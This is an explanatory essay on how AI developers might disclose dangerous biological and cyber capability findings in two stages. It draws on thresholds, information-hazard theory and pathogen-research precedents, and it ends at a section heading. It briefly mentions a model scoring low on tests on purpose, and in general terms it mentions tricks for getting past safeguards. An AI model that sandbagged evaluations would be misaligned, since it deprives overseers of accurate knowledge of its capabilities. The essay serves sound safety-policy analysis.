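# Two-stage disclosure of dangerous AI capability evaluation results

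## Capability evaluations, hazard thresholds and the problem of reporting them

Two-stage disclosure lets the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model warn others that the model has become dangerous without teaching anyone how to do harm with it. The developer first releases a short statement that the model has crossed a danger level fixed in advance. It then gives the details only to chosen recipients, or withholds them until a later date. The method is meant for models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. It builds on tests that developers and governments already run on new models.

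### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A well-behaved model's capabilities can still be dangerous because a person may misuse them.

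One common biology test consists of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. A harmless question might describe a yeast culture that failed to grow overnight, list the steps a student took, and ask which one was the mistake. Evaluators use such questions to assess biological weapons risk because they think a lack of practical laboratory skill stops many people who might otherwise try to make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with a cut-off at 60%, the score of a science undergraduate. A model that scores below the cut-off very probably lacks expert troubleshooting ability. Scoring above it is much weaker evidence that a model has that ability, since multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so the evaluators would have to test further.

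To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, evaluators often use capture the flag, a game from security training. They set up an isolated practice computer, hide a short string of text (the flag) where an ordinary visitor cannot reach it, and give the model tools to find it. If the model returns the string, it got in, so software can score the attempt without a human judge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's use of this format. Its staff found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a poor score in one area does not rule out a strong one in another.

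When quick automated tests like these produce something worrying, the AI Security Institute moves to slower methods. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time probing what the model can do. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take a few days and the most thorough work takes several weeks, but the institute advises against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone. A developer therefore tends to learn gradually that its model is dangerous, which makes it hard to say exactly when it knew.

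### What a full result contains

McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things that a good public report of a chemical or biological test should cover. Together with the raw records that evaluators keep, a full result comes to roughly this:

- the question asked, meaning the capability under test, the kind of attacker the evaluators had in mind, and a sample item with its answer
- the exact version of the model, and which of its safeguards were switched on
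- the elicitation, which is the field's word for how the testers drew out the model's abilities (by careful prompting, extra training, added software tools or the removal of refusals)
- the scores, with their uncertainty, the number of runs and a human score for comparison
- the transcripts of what the testers put to the model and what it produced
- the judgement of experts, including who they were and where they disagreed
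- the conclusion about the model's capability or risk, and what evidence would have overturned it

A low score means little to a reader who does not know how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it could perform much better when prompted to reason step by step. Readers therefore need to know how a model was tested, but a precise account of elicitation is also among the parts of a result most likely to help an attacker. This conflict causes much of the difficulty in reporting results.

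### Hazard thresholds and who sets them

A hazard threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says stronger measures are needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

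OpenAI also uses two levels. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability could open new ones. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

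A hit is a finding that a model has crossed a hazard threshold. A false hit is a reported crossing that did not happen, and a missed hit is a crossing that went unreported. Neither company defines its threshold as a test score, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed, so people must decide on mixed evidence. OpenAI has tightened security on the weaker finding that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Reporting that finding is not quite reporting a hit, though a hurried reader will probably take it for one.

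Developers mostly set these levels themselves. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies must define measurable risk tiers in advance, but they decide which level of risk is unacceptable (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risk thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The AI Security Institute thinks governments should play a significant role in setting thresholds and has begun drafting its own.

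Companies can change the thresholds they set. Anthropic revised its higher biology threshold in May 2026 to track the threat it had in mind more closely (Anthropic, 2026). The revision may well have been an improvement, but the phrase "crossed the biology threshold" is clear only to a reader who knows which company's threshold it refers to, and which version.

### Who needs the result

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must take internal steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the release of a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical level requires safeguards during development as well. Five groups outside the company can also use information about the crossing, and they need different parts of it.

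Members of the public need the conclusion in plain words, any precaution worth taking, and some reason to believe both. They can do little with a transcript. Existing rules require about this level of detail. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers covered by the law must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a model and say what part outside evaluators played.

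Governments need to know which capability has appeared, how sure the developer is, and how soon others are likely to have it. With that information, they can alert agencies and pay for countermeasures. To test the model themselves, they need much more of the evaluation file. State evaluators can make better use of it than most because they can read it alongside national-security information.

Rival developers need enough detail to check their own models for the same capability, and perhaps to avoid a risky training method. They also have the clearest motive of any audience to misuse the information. Shevlane and colleagues worried that sharing results before release would alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush their own, spending less time on safety. They suggested an early form of two-stage disclosure, in which developers would at first report only that a model had passed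 certain high thresholds, then share more at release.

Defenders are the people and organizations that run, repair or guard whatever the capability threatens. For a cyberattack, they include software maintainers and hospital technicians, and for a biological attack, they include public-health laboratories and companies that sell synthetic DNA. They need different amounts of detail. A maintainer has to know which flaw to repair, but a public-health laboratory could probably act on a general warning and some advice about what to watch for.

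Outside evaluators need the most from developers because they check whether the developer is right. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this need into access to the model, information about it, and time. More of each should reduce both false negatives and false positives. The EU Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. The detail developers give evaluators about their internal tests also varies widely, from a yes or no to full transcripts.

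### Why neither openness nor silence works

If a developer published the whole result, anyone could check it, and both defenders and attackers would have all the information they needed. Attackers could then try the same elicitation on another model with weaker safeguards. True information that creates a risk by spreading is known as an information hazard, and a full result can contain a good deal of it.

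A developer could instead publish nothing. This would keep the capability from spreading for a time, but defenders would lose months they could have used to prepare, and a rival might release a similar model without knowing what to test for. Outsiders would also have to trust the company on safety. McCaslin and colleagues give reasons not to, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and the drug company Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

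The conflict is sharper in some cases than in others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers can publish general details about a risk without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk. This is much less help to the first company that crosses a threshold than to later ones, but the first company's warning gives others the most time to respond.

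Developers already work between the two extremes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several of them share many details with national AI safety institutes. One developer promises in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to publish each model's risk classification "with care taken to minimize information hazards". McCaslin and colleagues would let a company omit hazardous details from its public report if it gives them to an independent body and prints a statement from that body.

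### The two stages and five choices

Two-stage disclosure turns these habits into a procedure. The developer sets a threshold, tests the model and decides whether it has a hit, meaning that the model crossed the threshold. If so, the developer issues a first-stage signal, a short statement that reports the hit without the details. The second-stage disclosure is the later or restricted release of those details. Anyone designing such a procedure has to settle five things.

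1. What triggers the signal. A developer that speaks after the first alarming automated score will raise more false alarms, and one that waits for the last expert's opinion may lose weeks. It also has to decide whether "cannot rule out" is enough.
2. What the signal contains. At its barest it gives only the fact of a crossing. It could also name the field, the threshold, the model and the developer's degree of confidence, or carry protective advice, meaning defensive steps that people can take without knowing the details.
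3. Who gets the details. The usual principle is need to know: a person receives restricted information only if their task requires it. Someone must still judge whose task does.
4. By when. The signal and the details each need a deadline, and the clock needs a starting point. An embargo, an agreement to keep details private until a set date or event, can govern what happens afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a useful discipline here: evaluators should publish a timeline of which audiences received results at each stage.
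5. Who can check. Without a check, a company could hide a hit, or announce a doubtful one because it makes the product sound powerful.

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, marks each place where it has removed text, and says it is working towards regular review by outsiders who see a fuller version. However, its policy requires a full review only when a report has lost important information to redaction and also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Heavy redaction of a biology finding would not by itself require one, although a trust that helps oversee the company may ask for a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a firmer arrangement, in which evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's and keep editorial control of their public report. The company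 could redact only sensitive material, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the missing parts affect the conclusions.

### A fictional example

Larkmoor is an invented developer, and Heron is its newest model, complete but unreleased. The company's published policy contains one of the stricter kinds of biology threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace specialists whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Heron scores far above the cut-off on a set of laboratory questions, so Larkmoor spends four weeks testing it more closely, with its refusals switched off and harmless tasks substituted for dangerous ones. Five outside biologists read the transcripts. Four conclude that Heron has crossed the threshold, and the fifth thinks the harmless tasks were too easy to show this. Larkmoor's safety staff agree with the four and record the threshold as crossed.

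The company now has a file with the prompts that drew out the ability, several hundred pages of transcripts, the scores and the five written opinions. It plans to release Heron in six weeks. It suspects that two rivals will have equally capable models within six months, and it knows of nobody who has announced such a finding. Larkmoor's staff draft a one-sentence first-stage signal saying that an unreleased Larkmoor model has crossed the company's biology threshold. One of the biologists objects that even the word "biology" reveals something. A health ministry official who is shown the same draft replies that the ministry can do nothing with it.

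## Separating a finding from its dangerous details

Larkmoor's staff assumed they could separate the conclusion of their tests from the dangerous details, publish the conclusion and restrict access to the details. The biologist who objected to the word "biology" doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly. Researchers who study viruses and toxins have tried to do the same with their own findings several times, with mixed results.

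### Hazards of data, ideas and attention

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several kinds, three of which matter for evaluation results.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. A capable team that hears of using nuclear fission to build a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and a demonstration that it can be done makes others more likely to succeed. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone intent on harm has many possible methods and little idea which would work best, so a warning that singles out one method saves them much of the search.

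Removing details from a report addresses data hazards but leaves the idea in place. It can also make the attention hazard worse, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two more serious examples, neither of which involved disclosing a method. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful, and went on to develop its own and use them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterrorism programme.

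Sometimes the finding itself is dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and Lewis and colleagues recount fears that someone would modify smallpox in the same way. Redacting the laboratory steps would probably have done little good, since a skilled reader could work out from the result what to try. Another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable. If so, publishing it revealed less than it seemed to. Other experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

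Larkmoor's result contains all three hazards. The prompts and transcripts are a data hazard, the fact that a model can stand in for weapons specialists is an idea hazard, and the word "biology" is an attention hazard. How much harm the idea and the word could do depends on what is already public. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filters off, and reported that the model beat every human expert score on its question-and-answer tests of biology. After that report, the news that another company's model is good at biology gives an attacker very little, but the news that a model can replace a weapons programme's experts would still give them something.

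Who the attackers are also matters. Lewis and colleagues argue that a few sophisticated attackers will probably rediscover an easy finding themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders, whereas many unskilled attackers might never find it without help. The same reasoning suggests withholding different information for different hazard thresholds. If the threshold concerns people with basic technical training, the prompts most need protection. A well-funded team could write its own prompts, so for a threshold that concerns such teams, the fact that a model can do the work may matter more.

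### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting the contents of a biology evaluation by who may see them. The proposal grew out of expert discussions held by the Forum, an association of AI companies.

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question; the field, such as virology; the type of test; the expertise of any human participants; headline results and the overall risk level; the study's limitations |
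| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors | The full account of the threat the test is meant to measure; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of the results; how the testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer, and others who must act on the information, such as national security agencies | Ways to exploit a particular model; training data that made a model better at a biology test; private test sets |

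For a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the public could learn that the questions concerned virology, read one of them with the virus's name removed, and compare the model's score with a human one. Trusted researchers could also learn what kind of attacker the evaluators had in mind and how they designed the test. If the evaluators had found a particular way to make the model give harmful answers, they would tell only the people who could fix the problem or had to guard against it. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer had fixed the problem, or after a fixed time such as 12 months.

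The tiers in the table are not entirely fixed. The Forum marks eight of its eighteen items as dependent on the result, including four in the public tier: the models tested, the sample tasks, the method of analysis and the headline findings. A headline finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish. The model's name should normally be public, unless the tests reveal a weakness in the model that would significantly raise the risk. Even then, the name should be public if the model is already released and outside experts could help fix the weakness.

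The Forum also discusses what to do when a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers may then keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level, which amounts to a first-stage signal. When a developer claims instead that its model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts want more openness than usual, because outsiders need to check a reassuring claim and there is less dangerous information to withhold if the model lacks the capability. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they would give outsiders more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones, making a false alarm harder to catch than a false reassurance. If a company's report is much thinner than its last one, an alert reader might also infer that the company had found a dangerous capability.

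Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods (how they had drawn out a model's abilities), but too few agreed to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a company state how many hours its testers spent, or name a broad approach such as giving the model tools, and share the rest only with people it trusts.

Canada's AI safety institute starts from the opposite presumption. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. The Canadian advice, in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is to be as open as possible by default and to make deliberate exceptions. (The network links government bodies that test AI.) The institute names three kinds of material to keep back, and for dangerous questions and tricks against safeguards it also proposes something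 to publish instead:

- Evaluators should keep back test questions that themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and describe how they wrote and validated the questions, perhaps with an invented example.
- They should keep back successful tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and describe the test only in general terms, after working out what a reader could infer from the description.
- They should keep back a large part of any test set, dangerous or not, because developers may otherwise train later models on the answers and make the scores worthless.

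The last exception protects the test rather than guarding against weapons. A company may withhold its questions for either reason or both, and readers will not know which unless the company explains. The institute would also give the developer of a tested model more than the Forum's middle tier allows, including the vulnerabilities themselves, so that the developer can fix them.

### What developers leave out

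A good redaction rule would remove the hazardous details and little else. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with comments from 23 outside experts. Assessors can use it to see how close companies come to this. They give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. They judge only the reporting, so a poor test described in full would score well.

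The standard allows some secrecy. Its example answer for the sample-question criterion redacts the pathogen, the change made to it and the protocol, but still shows what kind of answer is required, roughly how long each redacted passage is, and that the question was of average difficulty. This lets a reader judge how hard the test was without learning anything about weapons.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), three of STREAM's creators applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. STREAM has one set of criteria for answers graded by people and another for answers graded by software, and counting these alternatives together leaves 23 criteria. The researchers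 found that 16 of the 23 were each met at least in part by at least one company, and eight of those were met in full. No company met the other seven.

Individual tests scored lower than that combined score. The best-documented test in the o3 report wholly or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another test in that report met 8 of 22. The highest scores for a single test were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

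Some of the gaps may come from caution about hazards. None of the companies gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, either of which could help an attacker, though the researchers note that elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable. Other gaps are hard to explain by caution. No company said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out human scores, which the Frontier Model Forum considers safe to publish. When the researchers added expert scores from published work, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, which changes what a reader would conclude about the danger.

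Three reports from one season cannot represent the industry in late 2026, and the researchers' impression was that reporting had been getting more detailed. But their comparison shows that companies were leaving out a good deal they could have published safely. A company that says it withheld details for safety reasons may be right about some of them and have left out the rest out of habit.

### Bird flu: details with nobody to carry them

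The best-known attempt to publish a biological finding without its method failed. In the autumn of 2011, two teams were waiting to publish papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan had each produced viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Until then, researchers had been unsure whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals.

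The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both manuscripts. The board unanimously advised publishing the general conclusion without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, according to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The public would learn that a pandemic strain was possible and could prepare for one. The board had no legal authority over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes, so its advice was not binding. The government also promised a second stage, in which people with a legitimate need would get secure access to the details.

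The second stage never happened. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and cut versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that publishing the cut versions was not workable for these two papers. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories around the world could receive the missing details and deliver them, and the recipients would have had to keep them secret. No organization had this job, and Ken Berns, a member of the American board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

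The law was another obstacle. A 1985 presidential directive let American researchers publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, this left open publication and classification as the only options. Classifying the flu work was impractical because the teams had done it in unclassified laboratories. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) reports that the board learned at its March meeting that removing details would bring the papers under export controls, and that selective sharing was not feasible. That left the board with a yes-or-no decision on publication.

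Some of those in Geneva doubted that the cuts would have protected much. Both teams had used widely known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what was missing. An AI company has the same problem if it hides an elicitation method that any experienced tester would try within a week.

The details were also what defenders most wanted. Laboratories that track bird flu in the wild hoped to use the specific mutations as warning signs in the samples they collected. The general conclusion gave them a reason to worry but little else. Leaving out the mutations would have withheld them from attackers and surveillance laboratories alike, unless a working system of selective access shared them with the laboratories.

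At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka's revised paper be published in full, and voted 12 to 6 to let Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions be published after further revision. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

Berns attributed the reversal mainly to the lack of any way to pass on the details. The board's official findings, which the National Academies reprinted, emphasize new information instead. The researchers had clarified their results, and the majority now thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence had also made the mutations look more useful for surveillance. Six members still believed that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone do harm. Both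 explanations are probably partly true. The lack of a sharing mechanism applied equally to both papers, so it cannot explain why the votes on them differed. The board urged the government to build a secure way of sharing such findings, and wrote that the need had "never been more apparent".

### Botulinum "type H": a mistaken reason for secrecy

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a finding with its details removed. Two papers described a botulinum toxin that their authors believed to be new. Botulinum toxins cause a paralysis that can kill, and doctors treat it with antitoxins matched to the seven known types, A to G. The authors reported that the existing antitoxins did not neutralize this one, which became known as type H. They asked to keep the toxin gene's sequence out of the public databases, and the journal waived its usual requirement to deposit it because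 no antitoxin was available.

Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), a group that included journal editors and current or former members of the flu board, praised the decision in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*. They knew of no earlier life sciences paper from which data had been removed for security reasons. They expected the sequence to stay secret only until someone developed an antitoxin. They also noted that the journal had not settled how responsible scientists would get the sequence, who counted as a responsible scientist, or when the withholding would end.

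Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins for some 30 years, objected to the missing data and, more basically, doubted the finding in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014). The bacterium made two toxins at once, one plentiful and one scarce, and Johnson thought it extremely difficult to tell their effects apart in mice. A combination of existing antitoxins had protected the animals in the original researchers' own experiments, which suggested to Johnson that the reported toxin was a hybrid of known types.

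Other laboratories eventually received the strain, and their results contradicted the original claims. Lewis and colleagues cite the 2016 study, co-authored by Johnson, which found that the toxin was a hybrid neutralized by the existing type A antitoxin. The danger that had justified withholding the sequence was much smaller than it had seemed.

Withholding the sequence harmed defence in two ways. Fewer groups could work on a treatment, which Lewis and colleagues think would probably have slowed its development if the world had needed one. It was also harder to discover that a treatment already existed. In the meantime, according to the published record, health officials' antitoxins would fail, and most laboratories could not test this. Paul Keim, who had signed the approving editorial of 2013, wrote after the correction that scientists have an ethical duty to let others work against a potential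 harm, as well as a duty to limit misuse.

The laboratories that settled the matter used a strain that had been shared with them, so second-stage disclosure did work, though late and without a plan. Johnson could also see weaknesses in the experiments from the part that the journal published. The case is therefore not an argument against all withholding, but sceptical experts needed a quick and dependable way to get the withheld data, and they didn't have one.

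### AI-designed proteins: a custodian for the data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software no longer recognized them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, it told makers of the software about the problem. They improved the software, but it still missed a small share of the designs most likely to work.

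The conclusion, the broad method and the overall detection rates are public. An independent organization in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the rest. It holds the data and code in tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that produced the designs. Researchers who want restricted material apply to IBBIS, explaining who they are and how they intend to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement that requires confidentiality. IBBIS can move material to a less restricted tier when the hazard fades, and the arrangement provides for another body to take over if IBBIS closes.

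Most of these terms settle questions that the flu and botulinum cases left open. Microsoft does not choose who may check its work, which matters because a company has an interest in turning away its critics. Outsiders have to trust the committee instead, and a committee that worries mainly about leaks may be slow to admit an unfamiliar researcher with an awkward question. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that such platforms keep audit trails of who has used the data. Publishing the number of applications and refusals would also help.

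The team also had an easier problem than the flu researchers because the main defenders were a small number of screening companies and software makers that it could contact directly, and they had something specific to repair. An AI developer with a cyber finding is often in the same position. A developer whose model helps with biological weapons in general has no such group to contact, and may not know what to ask them to fix.

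### Can anyone find the mistakes?

The botulinum case is a warning about any finding reported without its evidence. Casadevall and colleagues give three scientific objections to removing data: others can no longer repeat the study, readers cannot see whether the data support the conclusion, and scientific results are owed to everyone, including people who will find uses for them that nobody can foresee. An undetected error about whether a model has crossed a hazard threshold could lead governments and rival companies to pursue a danger that does not exist, or could put a dangerous model on the market.

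Evaluation results do contain errors of this sort. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology test, using an easier format in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, ran both models in a harder format that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes this case and suggests that the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

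The same episode partly answers the objection. SecureBio needed the test, the models and the plain statement of the format that OpenAI had published, but it did not need OpenAI to publish any virology questions. Many of the mistakes that matter in an evaluation concern formats, sample sizes or human comparisons, and a developer can publish all of those without teaching anyone to make a weapon. The objection is strongest when the doubtful step is itself hazardous, as the gene sequence was.

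For those steps, the usual solution is to have someone else examine the withheld material. McCaslin and colleagues would rely on a statement from the independent body that has seen it. SecureBio has a more informative rule for its own reports. It withholds hazardous material but tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions, so they know at least whether the published material is enough to support those conclusions. It does not let developers cut its results to hide unfavourable findings, and it publishes corrections when it discovers mistakes. There are also technical methods for checking a result without seeing it, but they can prove only some kinds of claim.

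A statement from one checker is still much weaker than open publication. The checker may share the developer's assumptions or depend on the developer for its next contract, and it may vouch for the procedure without testing the conclusion. The person who did most to correct the botulinum finding in public was an experienced rival who thought poorly of the experiments, and a developer choosing its own reviewers would be unlikely to pick someone like that. Giving access to several outside groups, at least one of them sceptical, would come closer to what open science provides. But each added reader makes a leak more likely, so the number has to stay small while the details remain dangerous.

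A time limit on withholding helps with errors that nobody catches at first. If later researchers can open the withheld file after a year, or once defenders have a countermeasure, they can recheck the work. This is little help to a government that must act on the finding next month, and some biological details will stay dangerous for much longer than a year.

Larkmoor could do better than this without revealing dangerous details. Its fifth biologist thought the stand-in tasks had been too easy to show that Heron could replace a specialist. Since these tasks are harmless, the company can publish several of them with human specialists' scores and let outside biologists judge whether the dissenter was right.

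## What a bare threshold signal reveals

Larkmoor's draft signal is a single sentence stating that an unreleased Larkmoor model has crossed the company's biology threshold. The staff know which tests and opinions that statement is based on, but readers outside the company see only the word "crossed". In 2025 and 2026, AI companies used that word, or similar wording, for several different findings.

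### Shown, or only not ruled out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers many tests, including virology tasks, probing by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people work towards acquiring a biological weapon. After these tests, the company still could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that calls for Level 3.

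Other people tend to overstate a finding like that when they repeat it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, described the same decision in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) as indicating that the model "could potentially assist" with weapons development. That isn't wrong, but it turns a doubt about the tests into a statement about the model, which a headline could easily make stronger. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in November. That wording also needs care, because a company can treat a model as dangerous without having shown that it is.

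According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two biology thresholds, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A report that a model has not crossed a threshold can therefore be as uncertain as a report that it has. A model that recognizes a test could also score low on purpose, a possibility that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

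In Google's terms, a "threshold" can also be an early warning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places an "alert threshold" below each of its Critical Capability Levels, which are hazard thresholds in the sense used here. The alert is designed to go off when a model may not yet have reached the critical level but could do so before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Someone who read only that the model had "reached a cyber threshold" would wrongly conclude that it had reached the critical level.

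### Before and after safeguards

A model's safeguards include its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Tests with the safeguards removed show what the model can do, while tests with them in place show what a member of the public could get it to do, as far as the testers could discover. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result can mislead without the other, because the release decision depends on both.

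| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability underneath** | Probably safe to offer online, and to publish for download | Probably safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability underneath** | Possibly safe to offer online with restrictions, but not to publish for download | Not ready for any release until the safeguards improve |

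A report that a model has crossed a threshold normally puts it in the bottom row of this table. Google defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", and assesses the remaining risk separately. The bare signal doesn't show which column the model is in, and the column determines whether an attacker can use the capability now.

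Companies have not always made clear whether their results describe a model with or without its safeguards. When Meta released Llama 3.1, it said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but Bowen and colleagues could not tell which version this described. The difference matters a great deal for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could at that time remove them by retraining the model on their own data. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it still refused. OpenAI's report on o1 compared both versions, and Bowen and colleagues cited it as a precedent for the industry.

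Their survey dates from early 2025, and by October 2026 Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covered capability thresholds and the strength of the safeguards in separate chapters. Argon's release also shows why a reader needs to know about both. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026, and Google at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they received it without the usual guardrails. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened it to businesses, scientists and ordinary consumers. Argon could therefore have been correctly described as both too dangerous and fit for the public within the same fortnight, because the descriptions would have referred to different versions.

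In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks for the company's latest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He explained that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for a model of that ability. Telling the public that the safeguards were inadequate carried little risk because outsiders could not yet use the model. Saying the same of a model already on sale would invite people to try to misuse it. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give both sets of results to approved government bodies and tell the public at least which thresholds the model has crossed.

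### When a decision stands in for a signal

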